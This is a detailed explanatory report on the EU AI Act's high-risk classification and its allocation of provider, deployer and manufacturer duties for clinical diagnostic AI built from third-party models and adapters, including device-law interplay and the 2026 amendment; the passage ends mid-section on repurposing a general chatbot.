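# The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for clinical AI built on third-party models, and who carries them

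## The law, the actors and an example supply chain

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages over the following four years. The Act bans a handful of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and adds disclosure rules for uses such as chatbots and deepfakes. It sets no requirements for other AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the law, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* give an estimate from the drafting stage that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Software that suggests diagnoses to doctors is a strong candidate for the high-risk class, though a classification test decides each case.

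The Act is structured as a product-safety law. It rests on the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. Recital 46, one of the numbered explanations that come before the Act's binding articles, refers to this framework in the edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the template, whoever sells a product under their own name must first show that it meets the legal requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The seller then puts a CE mark on the product and monitors how it performs in use, while national authorities police the market. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, notes that EU lawmakers took the Act's categories of actors largely from this tradition, including the rules on medical devices.

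The template works well for a product with one maker. Clinical AI now often has several, and most of the difficulty starts there.

### Models and systems

The Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under Recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". For example, a file of trained weights, the numbers a model learns during training, is a model,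 and it becomes a system when someone adds a screen, a set of standing instructions and a connection to patient records.

The Act places different duties on providers of models and providers of systems. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information and supply it to authorities or to companies building on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties are the same whether a customer builds a spam filter or a cancer screening tool. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, have extra duties that the example below leaves aside. A system provider's duties depend mainly on the system's intended use, and only a system can be high-risk.

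*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a March 2026 paper, notes that laws such as the AI Act give model providers and system providers distinct obligations, but argues that terms coined for classical agents and early machine learning fit large language models badly. If the boundary between model and system is unclear, so is who carries which duty. This is a fair concern, but a company that ships only model weights is easy to tell apart from one that ships a finished application. It is harder to classify companies that do something in between.

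### The device regulations

Clinical software usually also falls under the European Union's device regulations, the term this report uses for two laws. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment of disease. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation 2017/746 (IVDR) covers products that examine specimens such as blood or tissue.

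Whether software is a medical device under the MDR depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use given in the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. Two companies could sell nearly identical software, one as a tool for summarising notes for the billing office and the other as a diagnostic aid, and only the second would clearly be selling a medical device. The AI Act defines intended purpose in almost the same way, so marketing copy can help establish it under both laws.

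Medical devices fall into classes by risk, from I (lowest) to III. A manufacturer can generally assess a class I device itself. It must go to a notified body for devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, and for class I devices that are sterile or have a measuring function, as the Romanian medicines and devices agency, ANM, explains. A notified body is an independent organisation that the authorities have designated to check products before they go on sale.

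The AI Act's high-risk requirements are meant to complement device law without duplicating it, by dealing with hazards specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and opacity. The EU's legislators gave this reason for having both laws in recital 37 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026 (hereafter "the 2026 amendment"). In practice, a device maker can add the AI checks to the risk and quality management it already runs.

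### The actors

The provider is the central figure in the AI Act. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. For a system, putting it into service under that name is enough. Three details in the definition catch people out:

- Paying a contractor to do the building does not make the contractor the provider.
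- Giving the product away free changes nothing.
- "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an organisation can become a provider without selling anything.

A provider that integrates a model into a system is also a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or someone else's.

A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a hospital, that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity.

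The device regulations define a manufacturer as the party that makes a device, or has it designed or made, and markets it under its own name. The AI Act's term "provider" has a similar meaning, and for clinical AI the two are usually the same company. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national device authorities, addressed the overlap in a joint FAQ, the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). According to *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, references to a manufacturer under device law should be read as references to a provider under the AI Act.

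The two laws' roles match less closely at the other end of the chain. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explainer of the same FAQ, cautions that a device-law "user" is not automatically an AI Act "deployer". Under the MDR, a user is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device, which includes a doctor using clinical software. The AI Act's deployer is whoever has authority over that use, which in a hospital will normally be the hospital itself.

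The Act also has roles for importers, distributors and authorised representatives, who matter mainly when a product comes from outside the EU. For simplicity, every company in the example is established in the EU and deals directly with the next.

### Four organisations and one diagnosis

Company A releases a general-purpose language model with 70 billion parameters (weights). Company B trains a clinical adapter for it. Company C combines the two into a tool that reads emergency-department notes and suggests diagnoses, and sells it under its own brand. Hospital D buys the tool and its doctors use it.

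The law fits B's contribution, an adapter, worst. An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that changes how a base model behaves while the base model's own weights stay fixed. In the common low-rank design, a layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, and the adapter adds a correction made from two thin matrices, U and V, so the layer computes (W + UV)x instead of Wx. Training changes only U and V. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W holds about 67 million numbers, while U and V with a rank of 16 together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. B can therefore add its clinical expertise by training and shipping a comparatively small file. The file does nothing without A's weights, but it may change the combined model's output about a patient with chest pain.

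Suppose such a patient arrives. The triage note records pain spreading to the back and a blood pressure that differs between the two arms, both warning signs of a tear in the aorta. The tool suggests a heart attack and acid reflux but omits the tear. A's model may handle rare conditions poorly. B's training data may have included too few such cases. C's software may have cut the note off before the blood pressure reading, or D may have let staff treat the list as complete. Several of these could be true at once, and no single organisation is well placed to see them all. The legal question is which of the four had to test for this failure, which had to pass on what it knew, and which had to watch for it.

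Three of the roles seem easy to assign at first. A is the provider of a general-purpose model, C is the provider of the AI system and the manufacturer of the device, and D is the deployer. These roles depend on what each organisation does, so rebranding or changing the tool can alter them.

B's role is harder to determine because the Act's definitions do not include the word "adapter". The closest text is again in recital 97, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu: general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". This does not settle whether B has made a new model and become its provider, or has only supplied a component to C.

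Supervision of the four would also be split. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so it supervises A, while national authorities supervise C and D. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office exclusive competence over many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but it excepted systems related to regulated products. If A bypassed B and C and sold a diagnostic device itself, it would therefore answer to the AI Office for the model and to a national authority for the device.

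### When the duties apply

The calendar below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendment. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas. Annex I lists the EU product laws, including the device regulations, that can make an AI system high-risk.

| Date | What starts to apply | Who it reaches in the example |
|---|---|---|
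| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, first prohibitions, AI literacy of staff | C and D |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | A, and B if its adapter makes a new model |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce the model duties | The same |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | C and D, if the tool has a listed use |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products such as medical devices | C and D, if the tool is high-risk as a device |

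Model providers had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2026, it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A model already on the market when the model duties began has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so A's position depends partly on the age of its model. Older high-risk systems have a separate grace period.

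As of December 2026, A's duties apply and can be enforced. The high-risk duties of C and D do not apply yet, and for a medical device they are more than a year and a half away. However, the MDR already applies in full to C's tool.

The high-risk duties were originally due earlier, with the Annex III duties due on 2 August 2026 and the product duties a year later, according to the unamended text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 113*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political agreement in May 2026. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, and delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months and the product duties by twelve.

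The legislators gave their reasons in recitals 2 and 40 of the 2026 amendment. The first was that harmonised standards were late. Companies rely on these standards to turn the Act's broad requirements into criteria that engineers can test against. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, C would have to work out for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or robustness in a diagnostic tool, and its assessor might disagree.

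The second reason was that member states were late in setting up their national authorities, which they had to name by August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). Some of these authorities designate the notified bodies that check products, so a country that sets them up late also holds up those bodies. The delay does not seem to have solved this problem. In its August 2026 notice on enforcement, the European Commission was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and resource them adequately.

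The amended article sets fixed new dates, with no provision for delaying them further if the standards are late again. However, a separate proposal would move medical devices out of the Act's main regime.

The amendment gave companies more time, but it also rewrote parts of Article 25, which governs what the companies in a supply chain owe one another, and changed the definition of a safety component. On the day it took effect, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advised companies not to wait, because the underlying obligations "remain unchanged and take considerable time to build". That is right about risk management and technical documentation, but less accurate about the supply chain because of those changes. Guides from before July 2026 can therefore be wrong on substance as well as on dates. Some of the Commission's own pages are also out of date. Its *Article 3* page carries the old definition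 of a safety component, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* still give August 2026 as the cut-off for high-risk systems already on the market.

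## When clinical AI counts as high-risk

The AI Act does not name diagnosis or treatment as high-risk uses. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Health care is not one of them, although a few health-related uses appear under essential services and biometrics. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so an authority cannot add diagnosis by analogy. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public summary page, mentions robot-assisted surgery, but as an example of a safety component in a product.

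Most diagnostic AI is still high-risk because the Act ties this classification to medical device law. Whether a particular system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose and device class.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the most detailed official reading of Article 6 so far. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had not published one by early December.

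### The device route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, which for a medical device means assessment by a notified body. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, calls this the product safety route.

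For clinical software, the test runs in this order:

1. Is the software an AI system at all? It has to infer from its input how to generate an output. A program that multiplies a patient's weight by a fixed dose per kilogram, following a rule that a person wrote, would normally fall outside the Act.
2. Is it a medical device, or a safety component of one? An AI system counts as the product itself if its maker markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and device law regulates it directly.
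3. Does device law require a notified body for that device?

How software is delivered does not affect whether it is high-risk. According to the European Commission, software updates, add-ons and remote services can be high-risk in their own right. Consumer products can also qualify, so a diagnostic app is not exempt just because it is sold to patients instead of hospitals.

### Rule 11 and the device classes

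The notified-body question turns on the device's class, and for software under the MDR the class usually comes from Rule 11, one of the classification rules in Annex VIII of that regulation. It works as follows:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
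- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Any software that informs a diagnosis or a treatment decision is at least class IIa under the MDR, and class IIa requires a notified body. A tool that helps to diagnose mild eczema and one that helps to diagnose strokes may be two classes apart, but both are therefore high-risk under the AI Act. Class I covers only medical software that neither informs such decisions nor monitors the body. An app that estimates fertile days for a couple trying to conceive is a plausible example.

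The table below follows MDCG 2025-6, the Medical Device Coordination Group's joint FAQ on the two laws. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the AI Act, also endorsed it as AIB 2025-1. The right-hand column assumes that the AI system is the device itself or a safety component of it.

| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, not sterile, no measuring function, not a reusable surgical instrument | No | No |
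| MDR class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic implants) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, not sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) of either regulation | No | No |

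The IVDR's classes run from A, the lowest risk, to D. Class A mostly covers laboratory instruments, specimen containers and general lab products, so AI that interprets a patient's sample will normally be in class B or above. In-house devices have their own conditions and avoid high-risk status less easily than the last row suggests.

A device's class under device law decides whether its AI is high-risk under the AI Act, but a high-risk label does not raise the device's class. A company therefore has to settle the device class first. It also has to watch for changes to device law, since proposals to revise Rule 11 could change whether software counts as high-risk even if the AI Act stays the same.

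The law firm Osborne Clarke disagrees with the top row of the table. Its *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) argues that makers of class I software cannot use self-certification "to argue out of high-risk AI status". The argument builds on a passage about toys and machinery in the European Commission's draft guidelines. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the third-party check if it applies harmonised standards in full. The Commission treats this option as equivalent to a third-party check, so a toy maker who takes it still has a high-risk product.

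This does not extend to class I software. The MDR lets the manufacturer assess an ordinary class I device itself, whether or not it applies any standard, so the manufacturer has no third-party requirement to opt out of. Osborne Clarke also notes that self-assessment does not depend on applying standards, but draws the opposite conclusion. The table in MDCG 2025-6 fits the wording of Article 6(1) better. But the table is not binding either, so a company that relies on class I status should keep its reasoning on file.

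### Safety components since July 2026

A stand-alone diagnostic tool is itself the device, so it does not have to be a safety component to count as high-risk. Whether AI is a safety component matters when it is part of a larger device, such as an infusion pump, a ventilator or a scanner.

The European Union's 2026 amendment rewrote the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14). A component now qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The old text also mentioned a safety function but did not define it, and the legislators worried that this would make the high-risk class too broad.

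They also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

- Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems that serve solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion where a failure would endanger health and safety.
- Paragraph 1c disregards third-party assessments that a product needs only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

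Paragraph 1b limits what a company can gain from describing its product as an assistant. The European Commission's draft guidelines compare the evidence for the two halves of the definition, which concern what a component is for and what happens if it fails. The evidence of purpose comes from instructions, technical documentation and promotional material, all of which the provider writes. The provider has less control over the evidence on failure, which comes from the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail and with what effects.

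The draft came out two months before the amendment took effect, so it quotes the old definition, but it already explained "safety function" in the way the legislators then adopted. It has no medical examples for this test. The closest example is a household gas appliance with an AI system that optimises combustion. The system's purpose is energy efficiency, but it is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only adjusts the heating schedule to the family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

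A hospital equivalent would be an AI module that shortens CT scans so that more patients fit into a day. Although its purpose is efficiency, the module is a safety component of the scanner if a malfunction could raise the radiation dose.

Under the draft, failure includes wrong outputs such as false negatives, as well as drift, delays and loss of availability. The danger must be more than theoretical, and inconvenience or purely financial loss does not count. Much is still open to dispute in medicine, where late or missing information can often hurt someone.

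### A scribe, a scheduler and a dose calculator

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes a summary for the record. If the maker sells it for documentation only, it probably has no medical purpose and is not a device. Article 6(1) then does not apply, even though a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could do serious harm. Paragraph 1b widens the meaning of "safety component", but Article 6(1) still requires the component to belong to a regulated product, and here there is none.

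If the maker of an AI scribe adds a panel of possible diagnoses or a warning about drug interactions, the software then informs clinical decisions. That makes it a medical device of at least class IIa and therefore high-risk. An ordinary software update can cause this change even if the underlying model stays the same, so a company with a documentation product should check each new feature against the MDR before release.

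A scheduling tool that fills cancelled appointments and balances clinic lists has no medical purpose, and if a manufacturer built it into a device as a convenience feature, paragraph 1a would normally exclude it. But a scheduler that reads referral letters and moves patients up or down the list by how ill they seem may well have a medical purpose, and its failure could delay urgent treatment. It may also come close to the triage and eligibility uses in Annex III.

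A dose calculator that learns from patient data to recommend an insulin dose is high-risk in almost any design. As a stand-alone product, it is at least class IIa because it provides information for a therapeutic decision, and probably higher because a wrong insulin dose can kill. Inside an insulin pump, it is a safety component because its failure could harm the patient. It would still be high-risk if its maker described it as a time-saver for nurses.

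### Health uses listed in Annex III

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. This test does not depend on device class or assessment by a notified body, so software that is not a medical device can qualify. Four of the listed uses matter most for health care.

**Emergency triage.** Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching emergency services, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems", in the copy of the Act on SpringLex (2024). Read literally, the quoted phrase is about dispatching triage systems, which makes no sense, but the Commission takes it to cover triage itself. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples from the draft guidelines, counts an AI system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if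 it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. It also counts a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service, and software that listens to an emergency call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening condition, but not software that only transcribes the call. Osborne Clarke add that the draft leaves out tools for managing medical appointments and identifying patients.

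**Eligibility for public health care.** Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or private bodies acting on their behalf, use to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care. Evaluating eligibility includes prioritising people. The European Commission's examples include software that ranks elderly people for a limited number of home-care hours. A system that invites women to a mammogram and checks their eligibility for the screening programme is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, unless someone uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

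**Insurance.** Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. One example in the draft is a model that predicts a risk group's annual medical costs and derives the premium from them. Software that checks whether a claim is valid after someone falls ill is outside point 5(c), although an error could hurt the patient just as much. Osborne Clarke read the draft to mean that either risk assessment or pricing alone is enough for point 5(c) to apply, and that it also covers private long-term care insurance.

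**Biometric categorisation.** Point 1(b) covers systems that sort people by sensitive attributes inferred from biometric data. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft counts gait, eye tracking, heartbeats and recordings of the heart (ECG) and brain (EEG) as biometric data, as well as faces and fingerprints. One example is a system that infers health data from recordings of how patients walk and sorts them into early and advanced stages of a disease.

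That last reading is surprisingly wide, since a cardiologist orders an ECG to examine the heart, not to identify or label the patient. It has some basis in the text, because the AI Act's definition of biometric data includes physiological characteristics and, unlike the one in EU data protection law, does not require that the data can identify a person uniquely. Many ECG tools are high-risk as devices anyway, so the reading makes the most difference for products outside device law, such as tools that sort study participants by disease stage. Osborne Clarke see no exception for these in the draft, though the Act's research exemption is a separate question.

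#### The filter in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The EU's 2026 amendment reduced the details required for registration.

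In a European Commission example close to clinical work, an official deciding on a person's healthcare benefits uses software that summarises medical reports. This use falls under point 5(a), but the filter exempts the software because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information before deciding.

The filter is never available to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling, so a tool that scores individual patients will rarely qualify. According to the European Commission, a provider also cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A doctor's role can only help to show that the software's task is procedural or preparatory. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on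 high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

Splitting a product into modules does not avoid high-risk status either. The European Commission would assess AI systems that together influence a decision about a person as one system, including chains of AI agents that pass work to each other. Suppose a vendor sells one module that extracts symptoms from a note and another that turns them into an urgency score. The extraction module might pass the filter alone, but not as part of that combination. A separable function that feeds nothing into the decision can still fall outside the high-risk system.

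### When both routes apply

Some tools qualify as high-risk by two routes. Software that recommends a triage level from a patient's vital signs and symptoms can be both a medical device of class IIa or above and an emergency triage system under Annex III. Osborne Clarke stress that under the draft both routes then apply, so the provider cannot choose between them.

The provider needs only one conformity assessment, however. The European Union's 2026 amendment added a rule for this case to Article 43(3), under which the provider follows the procedure in the product law, here the MDR or IVDR, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure. The notified body examines the device and the AI at the same time.

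An exemption under Article 6(3) has no effect on the device route. Software that performs only a preparatory task in triage is still high-risk if it is a class IIa device.

The start date is less clear for a system that meets both tests, because the duties for Annex III uses begin eight months before those for devices. Recital 40 of the amendment explains both dates but does not address such a system. Read literally, the rules make it high-risk under Annex III from December 2027, even though it is also a device. A company with a triage device would be wise to plan for the earlier date. The eight months matter because the provider needs a notified body for the combined assessment, and notified bodies are already short of time to prepare.

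### General-purpose systems and disclaimers

A general-purpose chatbot can answer an emergency nurse who asks which of three patients to see first. Whether this makes the chatbot high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the draft guidelines interpret strictly.

The European Commission assesses a system's intended purpose by first looking at the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

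Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is "insufficient" if the provider's examples, positioning or overall presentation promote those uses. Suppose Company A, the model developer in the example, also offers a chat application. Its terms prohibit medical use, but its website includes a testimonial from an emergency physician who uses it to triage patients in the waiting room. On the draft's reading, the application is a high-risk triage system. To keep it out of the high-risk class, A would have to state the limits clearly and concretely and keep all its materials consistent with them, which would mean removing the testimonial.

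The Commission's position is well supported when the marketing promotes a clinical use. The Act's definition of intended purpose expressly includes promotional and sales material, so a provider cannot advertise a use and then disclaim it elsewhere. Otherwise, any supplier could sell to hospitals and avoid the high-risk duties by adding one sentence to its terms.

The Commission's position is weaker when the provider has merely failed to exclude a use. The definition refers to the use "specified" in the provider's information, and a company that writes that its chatbot helps with "any task" has hardly specified patient triage. The draft also separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. Yet two paragraphs later, it relies on foreseeability to bring uses within the intended purpose. The Commission could answer that a use counts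 as misuse only if the provider has told people not to do it, but then the draft should explain how the two ideas fit together.

Article 25 also casts doubt on the view that broad marketing alone makes a general-purpose system high-risk. Under that article, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system that was not high-risk, and so makes it high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. The rule assumes that general-purpose systems often start outside the high-risk class. If broad marketing alone put them inside it, the rule would apply to far fewer systems, and responsibility would shift from the company that chose the clinical use to the company that built the general tool.

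Osborne Clarke does not contest the Commission's reading but points out that it could apply broadly. A hospital risk score might become a high-risk insurance tool if its results foreseeably reach underwriters and the provider has not ruled out that use throughout its documents. The firm advises companies to review how all their materials describe the product. This is sensible even if the final guidelines soften the wording, because a review takes less effort than an unexpected conformity assessment.

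The draft guidelines affect diagnosis less than these examples might suggest. Annex III does not list diagnosis, so discussing symptoms makes a general chatbot high-risk only if the chatbot is a medical device. That depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose under the MDR. The European Commission accepts that Article 6(1) does not extend product laws to new products, so its guidelines cannot turn a chatbot into a medical device by deeming it to have a medical purpose under the AI Act. National device authorities might still reach a similar result from the same marketing, but only under device law.

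### The example tool

Company C sells its tool for suggesting diagnoses, so the tool is a medical device. A language model that generates suggestions from free text is also clearly an AI system. Because the suggestions inform diagnostic decisions, the tool is in at least class IIa.

Its exact class depends on the harm that those decisions may cause. A missed tear in the aorta can kill a patient within hours, so a plain reading of Rule 11 points to class III. C might argue for a lower class because a doctor examines the patient and orders scans whatever the tool suggests. C and its notified body would have to settle the class, which will affect how much clinical evidence C needs. Whichever class applies, the tool is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, because classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body. The high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028.

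As sold, the tool does not rank patients, so Annex III probably does not apply. But if C adds a red, amber or green urgency label, or advertises that the tool helps staff "see the sickest patients first", the tool also becomes an emergency triage system, and on the literal reading the duties for it start in December 2027.

Company A's model and Company B's adapter cannot be high-risk on their own, because only a system can be high-risk. C cannot lower its system's classification by citing them, and Hospital D's promise that a doctor will check every suggestion does not lower it either.

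## Which company in the chain is the provider

Company C carries the provider's duties for its high-risk tool by default, because it markets the tool under its own name. The AI Act's definition of a provider sets no minimum for how much of the system the provider must have built. C could use A's weights and B's adapter unchanged, add only a page of standing instructions and a user interface, and still be the provider of the whole system. If the tool misses a torn aorta because B's training data contained too few such cases, C was still responsible for testing for that weakness.

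The test for who provides the general-purpose model inside the tool differs from the test for who provides the system. The system's provider depends on whose name is on the system, who changed it and who set its purpose. When a company modifies a model, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computing went into the modification to judge whether that company becomes the model's provider.

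Article 25 of the Act covers when someone other than the original seller becomes the system's provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, rewrote paragraph 2 and part of paragraph 4, which deal mostly with sharing information. It did not change paragraphs 1 and 3, which determine who the provider is, so older guides are still usable on that point.

### AI built into a larger device

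A ventilator maker might buy an AI module that senses when a patient is struggling against the machine and adjusts the pressure. The module is a safety component because a fault could injure the patient. Under Article 25(3) of the EU AI Act, the ventilator maker is the module's provider if it sells the module with the ventilator under its own name. It is also the provider if it puts the module into service under its own name later, for instance by installing it on ventilators already in use. In either case, the software company that wrote the module is only a supplier.

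This keeps the AI duties with the company that is already responsible for the ventilator under the MDR and deals with its notified body. But the rule depends on whose name the module is sold under. If the software house sold it directly to hospitals as an add-on under its own brand, the software house would be the provider under the ordinary definition. C doesn't need paragraph 3, because its tool is the device itself.

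### Taking over the provider's role

Article 25(1) lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, whether or not anyone intends it. The original provider then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", but it must help the new provider with information and access unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The quoted words most naturally mean that C would remain the provider of the unmodified copies it had sold to everyone else.

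#### Putting a new name on it

If a medical supplies distributor puts its own logo and product name on C's tool and sells it otherwise unchanged, the distributor becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(a). It must then be able to show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, although it may never have seen the training data or test results.

The paragraph applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. The distributor and C can therefore agree that C keeps doing the testing and the paperwork. It is less clear whether such a contract also changes who answers to the authorities. The other two routes have no such wording, which suggests that legislators wanted contracts to count for more here. But it would be odd if a private agreement could bind a regulator.

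The MDR is more precise. A distributor that sells a device under its own name becomes the manufacturer unless it has an agreement under which the label names the actual manufacturer and that manufacturer remains responsible. A distributor of C's tool would be wise to have such an agreement whatever the AI Act turns out to require.

#### Substantial modification

The second route, Article 25(1)(b), applies to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, if the system stays high-risk. The definition is in Article 3(23), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. A change made after release is a substantial modification if two things are true:

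- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose covered by that assessment.

Recital 128 sets a slightly lower threshold than the definition in Article 3(23). Under the recital, a new conformity assessment is needed when a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the article, compliance has to be affected. A company that believes its changed system still complies would prefer the article, which is also the binding text, but it would still need test results to support that belief.

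In a clinical example, C has had its tool assessed for adults in emergency departments. A reseller retrains the adapter on children's records, connects the tool to laboratory results and sells it to children's hospitals. The intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so a new group of patients changes it. C's assessment also didn't cover the new data. The reseller becomes the provider, even if it leaves C's name on the product.

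Most real changes are smaller. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and had support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft. It starts with a similarly clear case in recruitment, then removes elements of it. An employer might retrain its screening tool every year on new applications of the same kind, or use the vendor's settings page to lower the shortlist cut-off. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data.

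Hospital D could do much the same to C's tool. If D sets it to show only diagnoses with an estimated probability above 10%, a torn aorta at 6% disappears from the list. Whether this substantially modifies the tool depends largely on C's documentation. If C offered that setting and tested the tool across its range, the change was foreseen and D remains a deployer. If D's staff bypassed a limit C had built in, D has a much weaker case for still being a deployer.

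C therefore has some control over who carries the burden, which CERRE describes as a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment requires more testing from C but lets its customers adjust the tool without becoming providers. If the assessment is narrow, a customer could become a provider by changing a setting.

The definition works less well when several systems feed each other. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four products from four vendors around surgery. The first scores each patient's risk before the operation. An anaesthesia advice tool and a ward alarm both use that score, and a bed-management tool uses the alarm's output. The first vendor recalibrates its score on newer patients, under a change plan it declared in advance, and the score becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the ward alarm sets looser thresholds for low-risk patients, and its maker validated it against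 the old scores. The alarm may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though its own software has not changed.

Probably no one in this case has made a substantial modification, so each vendor remains the provider of its own product and no one is clearly the provider of the combination. The hospital connected the products, but that alone does not settle who the provider is if each maker had planned for the connection. CERRE leaves the question open. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised guidance on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The AI Office was still developing it in June 2026.

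#### Giving it a new purpose

A hospital IT firm licenses a general chatbot whose maker sells it for drafting and summarising office documents. The firm writes a template that inserts an emergency note into a request for the five most likely diagnoses, with reasons. It connects the template to the hospital's records system and sells the result as a diagnostic aid, without training any model or changing any weights.

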